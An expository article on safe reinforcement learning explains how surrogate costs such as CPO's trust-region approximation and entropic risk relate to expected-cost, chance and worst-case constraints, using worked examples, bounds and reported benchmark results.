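# Surrogate Costs in Safe Reinforcement Learning and When They Converge to the True Constraint

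## Cost constraints in reinforcement learning and why they are replaced by surrogates

In safe reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm, wear or expense within a limit. The measure the designer cares about, such as the chance of a collision, is often hard to estimate from experience and hard to reduce by the usual methods. Researchers therefore constrain a more convenient quantity, called a surrogate cost, instead. Most surrogates have a parameter that sets how closely they follow the original measure. The best policy under the surrogate may not be close to the best one under the original constraint, and a closer match usually requires more data or reduces stability or reward.

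### Policies, trajectories and costs

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot's controller, acts in a sequence of steps. At step t it observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a number, the reward r(s_t, a_t). The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, so the process is a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one run from start to finish. One policy can produce many trajectories because the environment, and often the policy too, is random. The goal is usually to find the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)], where the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn from trajectories it samples.

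A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) assigns each step a cost c(s_t, a_t) alongside the reward. The cost could record battery drain or a step spent in a hazardous area. The designer sets a limit d on the cumulative cost C = Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t), the discounted sum of costs along one trajectory. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

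A designer could drop the constraints and subtract a weighted cost from the reward instead, but the weight is hard to choose. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) point out in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that there is no straightforward relation between the weight and the resulting probability of staying safe, and that a large weight can produce an agent that is safe only because it never reaches its goal.

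### Three candidates for the true constraint

C is random, so "the cost must stay within d" is not yet a precise requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of making it precise. Authors who speak of the "true" constraint usually mean one of these three, or a near variant:

- The expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ d: the mean cost stays within the limit.
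- The violation-probability constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ: the cost exceeds the limit with at most a small probability δ. Many papers call it a chance constraint.
- The worst-case constraint, P(C ≤ d) = 1: the cost stays within the limit with probability one.

Suppose a policy has cumulative cost 10 with probability 0.01 and cost 0 otherwise, and the limit is 5. Its mean cost is 0.1, well below the limit, so it meets the expected-cost constraint. It exceeds the limit in 1% of trajectories, which is acceptable at δ = 0.05 but not at δ = 0.001. Its worst-case cost is 10, so it fails the worst-case constraint, and it would still fail if that outcome occurred once in a billion runs. This policy and limit are the running example from here on.

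The worst-case constraint implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. If the rare cost in the example were 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would rise to 10 and break the limit, while the violation probability would still be 1%. When costs are never negative, the mean does bound the violation probability through Markov's inequality, P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d. A designer can therefore keep the violation probability to at most δ by holding the mean cost to δd, a far tighter limit than d.

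Many papers define violation by states instead of by a budget, requiring the agent to remain in a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the same constraint with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, no discounting and d = 0. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) observe in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that, with this cost, a policy can satisfy an expected-cost limit above zero even if every trajectory has an unsafe moment, provided that such moments are few. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also criticizes overall budgets because low costs early in a run can offset high costs later, so a policy can stay within budget and still behave unacceptably after certain histories.

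Expected cost is still a reasonable choice for some problems. If C is the electricity that a delivery robot uses in a day, the operator of a large fleet pays for the average and has little reason to care if one robot uses much more on one day. Wachi and colleagues note that worst-case constraints, which must hold almost surely, usually lower the reward, and in an environment with unbounded random disturbances there may be no policy that satisfies one.

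### Why the last two are hard to optimise

The violation probability is the mean of an indicator that equals 1 when the cost C exceeds the limit d and 0 otherwise. The indicator is flat on both sides of the limit and jumps at it, so its derivative with respect to C is zero wherever it exists. With a limit of 5, for example, the indicator is 0 for costs of 0 and 4.9, and 1 for costs of 5.1 and 500. An algorithm that improves a policy by differentiating through the cost therefore gets a gradient of zero, which doesn't show how to change the policy to reduce violations.

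Authors sometimes turn this into the claim that the violation probability has no usable gradient, which is too strong. Policy-gradient methods differentiate the probabilities of the actions and leave the cost function alone, and for the violation probability they give

∇P(C > d) = E[ 1{C > d} · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ],

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they believed to be the first explicit expression of this kind for safety probabilities. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general version, for any bounded function of the trajectory, from the classical likelihood-ratio identity. So the gradient exists and sampled trajectories give an unbiased estimate of it.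 The trouble is the noise in that estimate. In the running example 99 trajectories out of 100 contribute exactly zero to the average above. The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues works with the probability of staying safe, where the problem is reversed: the simplest estimator is zero whenever any step of the run was unsafe. They reduce the noise by training a second model to predict the chance of remaining safe from each point onward.

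The probability of a violation becomes harder to estimate as the policy improves and violations become rarer. If violations occur with probability p and the learner samples N trajectories, the variance of the estimated probability, divided by p², is (1 − p)/(pN). *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that under some regularity conditions the gradient estimate degrades at the same rate, 1/(pN). In the running example, where p = 0.01, 1,000 trajectories contain about ten violations and give an estimate with a relative standard error of roughly 31%. At p = 0.0001, the same accuracy takes about 100,000 trajectories. Sampling alone cannot establish that a worst-case constraint is met, because no finite number of trajectories without a violation can show that the probability is zero. Even when the true probability is 1%, there is about a 5% chance that 300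 trajectories will contain no violations.

The remaining obstacle is that, unlike expected cost, neither constraint is a plain sum of per-step costs. The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair, and expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies. A small CMDP with known transitions can therefore be solved as a linear program. Larger ones can be handled with the Bellman recursion, which computes the expected cost from a state as the immediate cost plus the expected cost from the next state. The violation probability has no such recursion in the original state, because an agent that has used 4 of its 5 units of budget faces a different risk from one in the same state that has used none.

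The standard repair is to add the remaining budget b to the state. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, write q(s, b, t) for the probability that the budget runs out, starting from state s with budget b at step t, and obtain

q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, t + 1),

where the sum runs over next states s′, a is the policy's action and b′ is the budget left after paying for it. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) likewise turns a chance constraint into an ordinary CMDP by enlarging the state. This weakens the case for surrogates somewhat, and Lu and Yi go further: in finite problems with few possible successors to each action, they prove that learning under a chance constraint needs no more samples, up to logarithmic factors, than their lower bound requires. But their theorem assumes a planner that can solve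 the enlarged problem, and they do not claim that such a planner runs in reasonable time. The budget also has to be rounded to a grid, and each further constraint adds another dimension to the table.

### Lagrangian relaxation, strict feasibility and the duality gap

Lagrangian relaxation replaces a constraint with a penalty. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian of the expected-cost problem is L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(E[C] − d). When reward and cost share a discount factor, maximising L over policies for a fixed λ is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward r − λc, so any existing algorithm applies. The maximum, g(λ), is never below the best constrained return, because the term −λ(E[C] − d) is zero or positive for every policy that meets the constraint. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises this upper bound. In practice, an algorithm alternates between improving the policy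 and updating λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d)), where η is the step size. The multiplier rises while the mean cost is over the limit and falls when it is under the limit.

Strict feasibility, or the Slater condition, holds when some policy satisfies the constraint strictly, here E[C] < d. It keeps the optimal multiplier finite. If some policy has return J₀ and slack ζ = d − E[C] > 0, then g(λ) is at least J₀ + λζ, so a very large λ cannot minimise g(λ). When the dual optimum equals the best constrained return J*, the optimal multiplier is at most (J* − J₀)/ζ. The condition always fails for a worst-case constraint written as P(C > d) ≤ 0, because the probability of violation cannot be negative.

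The duality gap is the difference between the dual optimum and the best constrained return. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this gap is zero for bounded rewards and costs, strict feasibility and unrestricted randomised policies, even though expected return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits. Because the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, some policy has exactly this average, and its return and cost are the averages of those of the original two policies. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, which together with strict feasibility implies that the gap is zero. For neural-network policies that can approximate every policy to within ε, the remaining error is proportional to ε/(1 − γ).

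*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this theorem that constrained learning is in principle no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the search for the multiplier. However, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier can still violate the constraint. Consider a one-step problem in which a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, a risky action has reward 1 and cost 10, and the limit on mean cost is 5. The best policy takes the risky action half the time, for a return of 0.5 and a mean cost of 5. At λ = 0.1 both actions have penalised reward 0, so g(0.1) = 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which equals the best return, and the gap is zero. But every policy maximises the Lagrangian at this multiplier, including the one that always takes the risky action and has mean cost 10. Without randomisation, the best permissible return would be 0. The optimal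 policy therefore has to randomise, and it exceeds a cost of 5 in half of its runs.

The result does not hold in every setting. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive gap, in which the policy must meet its constraint for every set of transition probabilities in a range. The gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a point. For violation-probability constraints on policies that see only the current state, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap, but not that it is zero.

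### The families of surrogates

A surrogate is conservative if every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the true constraint. For safe sets, a simple conservative surrogate comes from the union bound. The probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that expected number at or below δ also keeps the probability at or below δ. This surrogate is an ordinary expected-cost constraint, but it is much stricter than the true constraint when unsafe steps come in clusters. An agent that enters a hazard in 1% of runs and stays there for 20 steps has an expected count of 0.2, twenty times its violation probability. Chen and colleagues bound the loss in return from using this surrogate by λ̂δT/(T + 1), where T is the last time step and λ̂ is the surrogate problem's optimal multiplier. Because λ̂ can grow as δ shrinks, a small δ does not guarantee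 a small bound.

Tangri and Calliess instead use Cantelli's inequality, which requires only the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost. When μ < d, it gives P(C > d) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (d − μ)²). In the running example, this bound is 0.99/25, or about 4%, compared with a Markov bound of 2% and a true probability of 1%. If δ is 3%, the policy satisfies the true constraint and the Markov surrogate but violates the Cantelli surrogate.

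Other surrogates are conservative only for some parameter settings, or not at all. In the table below, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, and entropic risk is (1/β) log E[exp(βC)]. A separate section covers the limits of entropic risk. The penalty row describes the policy that maximises the penalised reward. The other rows hold for one fixed policy with bounded, non-negative cost, and they don't establish whether the best policies also converge.

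| Surrogate | Parameter | At the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, approximated near the current policy | Trust-region size κ, the largest average divergence allowed per update | Expected cost | No reliable constraint, because the approximation error has no useful bound |
| Entropic risk | Risk parameter β | Expected cost (β → 0) | Worst case (β → ∞) |
| Smoothed indicator of violation | Smoothing width τ | Violation probability (τ → 0) | No useful constraint, because all trajectories score nearly alike |
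| Fixed penalty for breaking the limit | Penalty size Δ | No constraint (Δ = 0) | Worst case, if some policy can meet it (Δ → ∞) |
| Power of the cost, E[C^p]^(1/p) | Exponent p | Expected cost (p = 1) | Worst case (p → ∞) |
| CVaR | Fraction of outcomes in the tail | Worst case (fraction → 0) | Expected cost (fraction = 1) |
| Cantelli bound | Permitted probability δ | Mean within d and no variance at all (δ → 0) | Expected cost (δ → 1) |

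## Keeping the expected cost and approximating it near the current policy

Many algorithms keep the expected-cost constraint, E[C] ≤ d, as the true requirement and approximate it only while they update the policy. The expected cost can be low even when rare disasters occur, but it is additive, has a Bellman recursion, and leaves no duality gap when the problem is strictly feasible and policies are unrestricted. A neural network can also learn the expected future cost from short stretches of experience.

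The remaining difficulty is in the policy update, where the algorithm must evaluate a new policy using only trajectories from the current one. Running every candidate would take too much data, and reweighting old trajectories to match a new policy gives very noisy estimates when runs are long. A surrogate that only has to be accurate near the current policy avoids both problems.

### The surrogate in Constrained Policy Optimization

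Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive such a surrogate from an exact identity. Write J_C(π) for the expected cumulative cost of policy π, and V(s) for its expected future cost from state s. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra cost to be expected from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, compared with following π throughout:

A(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

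Now run a second policy π′ and add up the discounted advantages along its trajectory. Each later V(s_t) enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel on average. Only the trajectory's cost minus V(s_0) remains. Taking the mean gives the performance-difference identity:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with s drawn from ρ_π′ and a from π′.

Here ρ_π′ is the discounted frequency with which π′ visits each state, scaled to sum to one. The identity holds for any two policies, but ρ_π′ is unknown until π′ has run. Achiam and colleagues therefore substitute the state frequencies of the current policy π_k, from which they already have samples. The constraint on a new policy π becomes

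J_C(π_k) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d, with s drawn from ρ_πk and a from π.

Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), chooses the policy with the highest average reward advantage on the same states, subject to this constraint and a trust region. The trust region limits the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities have changed, to κ.

A two-step example shows the error this substitution introduces. A robot enters a narrow corridor with probability 0.1, and once inside it moves carelessly with probability 0.1, at a cost of 10. Without discounting, its expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1. If a new policy raises both probabilities to 0.2, the true cost rises to 0.4. The surrogate starts from the original 0.1, then adds 0.1 for entering the corridor more often and 0.1 for more careless movement on the old number of visits, for a total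 of 0.3. It omits the extra careless movement on the additional visits. If both probabilities rise only to 0.15, the true cost is 0.225 and the surrogate cost is 0.2. Halving the change in the probabilities therefore cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.025.

The same pattern holds in general for smoothly parametrised policies, because the surrogate matches the value and gradient of the expected cost at the current policy, as Tangri and Calliess note. The error disappears as κ → 0. It also disappears if the policy stops changing, because the average advantage is zero when the new policy equals the old one. If CPO stops changing a policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint, that policy also satisfies the expected-cost constraint, provided that the algorithm has estimated the cost correctly. The approximation matters mainly for violations during training.

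### What the trust-region bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues bound the violation that one such update can cause:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2κ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The proof first shows that the error from using the old state frequencies is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) times the total-variation distance between the old and new frequencies. It then shows that this distance is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities, because one changed action can alter every later state. Pinsker's inequality bounds the average action distance by √(κ/2), and multiplying the three factors gives the result.

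With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, no trajectory can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is true but useless at this setting. To reduce the permitted excess to 1 with the same γ and ε, κ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly two million times smaller. Achiam and colleagues used κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. These values of κ and γ give a permitted excess of about 5,600ε.

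The bound tends to d as κ → 0, since bounded costs keep ε bounded. In practice ε also shrinks as the policies approach each other, because a policy's average advantage over itself is zero. But ε is a maximum over all states and κ limits only an average, so a large policy change in a state the old policy rarely visited can leave ε large even when κ is small.

Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, showed that as γ approaches 1, the improvement guaranteed by the corresponding bound on reward goes to minus infinity, even after multiplying by 1 − γ to convert discounted totals to per-step averages. They derived a finite bound for long-run averages by replacing the discount term with Kemeny's constant, the mean number of steps to reach a state drawn at random from the long-run distribution. Their main result assumes that every policy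 can eventually reach every state from every other, which is false for a robot that can break irreparably. The constant is also impractical to compute in large problems.

Achiam and colleagues show that adding a suitable multiple of the square root of the KL divergence to the surrogate cost gives an upper bound on the true cost. Constraining this conservative surrogate would make the update stricter, but when γ is close to 1 the added term is so steep that the policy barely moves, so CPO omits the term and uses a fixed trust region. The implementation also linearises the reward and cost and replaces the divergence with a quadratic. It then searches backwards along the proposed step until the sampled constraints hold. If no step in the trust region is feasible, it takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

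CPO stayed much closer to its limits than the bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a strip. They also trained the first two to collect apples without touching bombs. CPO held the constrained cost near its limit, while a primal-dual method with equivalent trust-region steps often overshot or undershot it. For all but one task, the cost in this comparison included an added term for the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon. In a separate comparison without that term, CPO nearly met the constraint on the original cost.

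Later tests were less favourable. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) ran CPO on simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25 and measured average costs of 26.9 on PointGoal and 33.3 on CarButton. These overshoots are modest, but they matter to a user who needs the limit to hold.

### Quadratic surrogates and stationary points

Keeping each update close to the constraint does not establish where the sequence of updates ends. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this question with surrogates that are convex in the policy's parameters θ. At iteration k they sample the cost D_k and its gradient g_k at the current parameters θ_k, and form

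D̃(θ) = D_k + g_k · (θ − θ_k) + m‖θ − θ_k‖²,

where m is any fixed positive constant. They do the same for the negative reward. Each new quadratic enters a running weighted average with its predecessors, which dampens sampling noise. The algorithm minimises the averaged negative reward subject to the averaged cost being within the limit, and moves θ_k part of the way towards the solution. The convex problem can be infeasible even when the original one is not, in which case the algorithm looks for the parameters that need the smallest relaxation of the limit.

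Yu and colleagues prove that the parameters converge with probability one to a stationary point of the original nonconvex problem. They assume bounded rewards and costs, a closed and bounded set of parameters, and suitable schedules for the averaging weights and step sizes. They favor this approach over Lagrangian relaxation partly for computational reasons, since each value of the multiplier defines a new reinforcement-learning problem. They also note that existing theory guarantees only stationary points for those inner problems, and that a saddle point found with a restricted multiplier may not be stationary for the CMDP.

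At a stationary point, no small change of parameters improves the return to first order without violating the constraint, but a much better policy may exist elsewhere. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left for a return of 5 or on the right for 8, and its policy has one parameter, the steering angle. Once it has learned to pass on the left, every small turn to the right brings it closer to the obstacle and lowers its return. The left route is stationary and satisfies the constraint, but its return is 3 below the best. The zero-duality-gap theorem does not help here because it compares optimal values and does not guarantee where a local search stops.

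### Trust-region updates with a cost limit of zero

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which CPO gets stuck even with exact calculations. The paper considers tasks in which any cost is a catastrophe. When costs are never negative, the expected cost is zero only if the cost is zero with probability one, so E[C] = 0 is equivalent to the worst-case constraint with d = 0. However, strict feasibility fails, and a Lagrange multiplier updated from the observed cost can only increase.

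In their example, the agent can earn a reward only by entering a second state, where one action is safe and another may incur a cost. The best policy enters and always takes the safe action, so it incurs no cost. Starting from a policy that mixes the actions, CPO cannot reach zero cost within the trust region, so it takes a recovery step that reduces cost as much as possible. Such steps never increase the probability of entering the second state. If the agent initially enters with probability 0.3, its return never exceeds 30% of the optimum.

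SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, so the update can also improve reward. In the example, the agent can then learn to avoid the dangerous action and still enter the state. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in finite MDPs, the cost converges to its minimum for any fraction above 0 and up to 1. For fractions below 1, the return also converges to the best achievable at that minimum cost. This result is stronger than stationarity, but it assumes an idealised update that optimises the true return and cost over all policies in the trust region. The practical version computes one step for reward and another for cost, then mixes them in the proportion that gives the required cost reduction to first order.

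Wagner and colleagues compared this version with ten other algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They set the fraction to 0.75 and every baseline's cost limit to zero. They scored each method by the share of episodes without any violation and by "safe reward", the average return with unsafe episodes counted as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO: violation-free episodes | SB-TRPO: safe reward | CPO: violation-free episodes | CPO: safe reward |
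|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO earned far more reward at the same level of safety. On the two Goal tasks, it made progress where CPO did not, but about a third of its episodes contained a violation. The convergence to zero cost therefore did not hold for neural networks trained on samples. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards at deployment.

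### Tightening the surrogate by a confidence margin

Sampling noise affects the constraint even before the policy changes, because the algorithm has to estimate the current cost. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) studies this problem in training runs with thousands of simulated environments, each contributing only ten steps per update. Few episodes finish between updates, so the algorithm rarely observes a complete episode's cost. Lim and Yoo start groups of environments at different points in the episode and combine the short segments into an estimate Ĵ of the full-episode cost.

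They then require Ĵ plus two margins to stay within the limit. The margin for sampling error is

√(2S² log(2/α)/N) + 7R log(2/α)/(3(N − 1)),

where N is the number of environments, S² the sample variance of their contributions, R the range of one contribution and α the permitted chance of error. A second margin allows for the fact that earlier policies produced the states from which the segments start. If the second margin is large enough, the current policy meets the expected-cost constraint with probability at least 1 − α. This probability refers to errors in estimating the mean, so individual episodes may exceed the limit much more often. The guarantee also covers only the policy that produced the data, and the next update still carries CPO's approximation error.

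Lim and Yoo tested the margins with CPO at a cost limit of 25. The table gives the reward and cost, averaged over eight training runs, for the version that estimates Ĵ from sampled costs.

| Task and number of environments | Reward / cost without margins | Reward / cost with margins |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, 2,000 | 14.6 / 27.1 | 7.6 / 13.9 |
| Point Goal, 8,000 | 21.2 / 27.0 | 18.8 / 21.2 |
| Car Goal, 2,000 | 25.1 / 28.6 | 18.5 / 14.4 |
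| Car Goal, 8,000 | 32.2 / 26.5 | 29.6 / 21.1 |

Without margins, the average cost slightly exceeded the limit in every case. With margins it fell below the limit, but on Point Goal with 2,000 environments the reward also fell by almost half. With 8,000 environments the reward fell by about 11%, because the sampling margin shrinks as N grows. A second version, which used a learned model to predict costs, exceeded the limit in three of six settings because the margins do not cover errors in the model. The margin for earlier policies also relies on a learned correction. Lim and Yoo found that most of the improvement came from the sampling margin.

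### Faster and smoother corrections

In Lagrangian methods, the multiplier reacts to violations only gradually, so the cost can swing above and below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues' Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) adds an immediate correction. If g is the amount by which the surrogate cost exceeds the limit, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖ to first order. For an excess of 5, the step is 5 when the gradient has length 1 and 0.5 when it has length 10. CSPO therefore adds a quadratic penalty on the excess, divided by the squared length of the gradient. A coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how much of the excess each correction aims to remove.

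The correction and its gradient are zero whenever the policy is within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the modified problem therefore has the same stationary solutions, with the same multipliers, as the original. Unlike an ordinary margin, the correction can speed up recovery without moving the solution, but it does not guarantee global optimality.

On each of nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, CSPO's average cost was within the limit of 25. On PointGoal, it reached a return of 23.8 at a cost of 23.7, compared with CPO's 22.6 at 26.9. On HalfCheetah, a running task, its return was lower than that of FOCOPS, an earlier first-order method. CSPO reached 2,008 at a cost of 15.5, while FOCOPS reached 2,871 at 20.3. Belouadah and colleagues used a correction strength of 0.85 for locomotion tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks, and they warn that sparse or discontinuous costs make the gradient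 estimate unreliable.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the objective that sets the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the usual dual objective depends on λ only through λ(d − E[C]). Its exact minimiser is zero when the mean cost is below the limit and jumps to the largest permitted value as soon as the cost exceeds it. Structural Dual Adaptation instead minimises

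ω log E[exp((R − λC)/ω)] + λ(d − E[C]) + λ²/(2ν),

where R is a trajectory's total reward, ω > 0 a temperature and ν > 0 sets the strength of the last term. The logarithm of the mean exponential gives more weight to trajectories with a high penalised return R − λC. Let M(λ) be the mean cost under those weights. Between its lower and upper limits, the multiplier satisfies

E[C] + M(λ) = d + λ/ν,

so it changes continuously with the policy, and it can become positive before the mean cost reaches the limit.

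How closely this surrogate matches the original problem depends on ν as well as the temperature. As ω → ∞, all trajectories receive equal weight and M(λ) tends to E[C], so the multiplier becomes positive once the mean cost exceeds half the limit. For the final policy to have a mean cost of exactly d, λ/ν must equal M(λ). The corresponding theorem therefore recovers the true optimum, for a problem with an added bonus for random actions, only when ν equals the optimal multiplier divided by its weighted cost, and a designer does not know that multiplier in advance.

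For other values of ν, the 2026 paper bounds the error in a finite setting. Suppose some policy has a mean cost at least ζ below the limit and a return at most G below the maximum. If the cap on the multiplier is high enough, the final violation is at most G/(νζ) and the loss of return is at most νC_max²/4, where C_max is the largest possible cumulative cost. Raising ν tightens the first bound and loosens the second. With C_max = 100 and G = ζ, a violation bound of 1 requires ν = 1, and the bound on lost return is then 2,500. If the reward per step is at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so a bound of 2,500 is uninformative. Convergence also requires the product of the policy's sensitivity to the multiplier and the multiplier's sensitivity to the policy to be below 1, and a larger ν makes this harder to satisfy.

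The experiments use neural networks, which the theorems do not cover. On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act from first-person camera images, the method achieved a higher mean reward than a human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the mean cost within budget. In four of those six, its mean cost was also lower than the baseline's.

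## Exponential surrogates and the limits of their risk parameter

An exponential surrogate averages exp(βC) instead of the cost C of each run, so high-cost runs count for far more than they do in an expected-cost constraint. At a risk parameter of β = 1, a run with a cost of 10 adds about 22,000 to the total, while a run with zero cost adds 1.

The criterion is older than safe reinforcement learning. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, used it to maximise the "certain equivalent" of a random reward, the fixed amount the decision maker would value equally. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, describe the paper as the first work in its field and the origin of the term "risk-sensitive Markov decision process". Howard and Matheson made the exponential the objective, whereas the surrogates below keep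 the expected return as the objective and apply the exponential only to the cost.

Exponentials suit sequential problems because exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y). The exponential of a trajectory's total cost is a product of one factor per step, so it has a recursion much like Bellman's, and the state doesn't need to include the remaining budget. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, cite earlier proofs that no other non-linear transformation of the return has this property. They say the main drawback is that β is hard to interpret and therefore hard to choose.

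### From the mean to the worst case

The average of exp(βC) is not in units of cost, so it cannot be compared directly with the limit d. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β converts it back, and the result is the entropic risk:

Ent_β(C) = (1/β) log E[exp(βC)], with β > 0.

A policy that always costs 3 has an entropic risk of 3 for every β. When the cost is random, the entropic risk is at least the mean, by Jensen's inequality, and at most the largest possible cost M, because exp(βC) never exceeds exp(βM). The entropic risk never falls as β rises. The constraint Ent_β(C) ≤ d is therefore at least as strict as the expected-cost constraint and never stricter than the worst-case constraint.

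For small β, expanding the exponential and then the logarithm gives

Ent_β(C) = E[C] + (β/2) Var(C) + terms of order β² and higher.

The entropic risk therefore tends to the mean as β → 0, and the first correction is a penalty on the variance. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that the exponential form is still easier to handle mathematically than the variance.

When costs lie between 0 and M, the entropic risk exceeds the mean by at most βM²/8. Let K(β) = log E[exp(βC)], which is zero at β = 0 and has slope E[C] there. Its second derivative is the variance of C when each outcome's probability is multiplied by exp(βC) and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Since C still lies between 0 and M, this variance is at most M²/4, the value reached when 0 and M are equally likely. Integrating twice gives K(β) ≤ βE[C] + β²M²/8, and dividing by β gives the bound. This is the standard proof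 of Hoeffding's lemma, from which Marthe and colleagues obtain the same bound.

At the other end, suppose that the largest cost M occurs with probability q. These outcomes alone contribute q · exp(βM) to the average, so

M − log(1/q)/β ≤ Ent_β(C) ≤ M.

The gap shrinks to zero as β → ∞. If no single outcome has the maximum cost, as with a continuous distribution, the same argument works for any level m just below M, using the probability that the cost is at least m. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) proves the corresponding limit for payoffs and notes that it ignores possible outcomes with probability zero, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. The limit therefore corresponds to the worst-case constraint, which also ignores such outcomes.

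In the running example, E[exp(βC)] = 0.99 + 0.01 · exp(10β). The mean is 0.1, the variance is 0.99 and log(1/q) is about 4.6.

| β | Entropic risk | Mean + (β/2) × variance | Upper bound, mean + βM²/8 | Lower bound, M − log(1/q)/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.35 | −36.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 0.35 | 6.35 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 5.40 | 0.60 | 12.60 | 5.39 |
| 10 | 9.54 | 5.05 | 125.10 | 9.54 |

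The variance approximation is reasonable at β = 0.1 but too small by a factor of five at β = 0.5. Above about β = 0.8, the upper bound exceeds 10, the largest possible cost, so it is uninformative. The lower bound is useless for small β but almost exact from β = 1.

These values depend on the units of cost. Multiplying every cost by k multiplies the entropic risk by k only if β is also divided by k. A designer who switches from dollars to cents must therefore divide β by 100 to keep the same constraint, and β = 1 may be cautious in one problem and almost risk-neutral in another. With M = 100, the upper bound guarantees that the entropic risk is within 1 of the mean only for β up to 0.0008.

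The entropic risk of the example policy reaches the limit of 5 at β = log(99)/5, or about 0.92. The policy satisfies the constraint Ent_β(C) ≤ 5 below that value and violates it above. If the cost of 10 instead had probability p, the policy would satisfy the constraint whenever p ≤ 1/(1 + exp(5β)). This threshold approaches 50% as β → 0 and is 7.6% at β = 0.5, 0.67% at β = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at β = 10. It is never zero, so no finite β reproduces the worst-case constraint.

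The entropic risk approaches the maximum at a rate that depends on the policy. If the cost of 10 had probability 10⁻⁹, the entropic risk at β = 10 would be 7.9 instead of 9.5. Because log(1/q) can be arbitrarily large, no single β makes the gap small for every policy. Unbounded costs can also make the surrogate unusable. For a lognormal cost, E[exp(βC)] is infinite for every positive β, even though the mean is finite.

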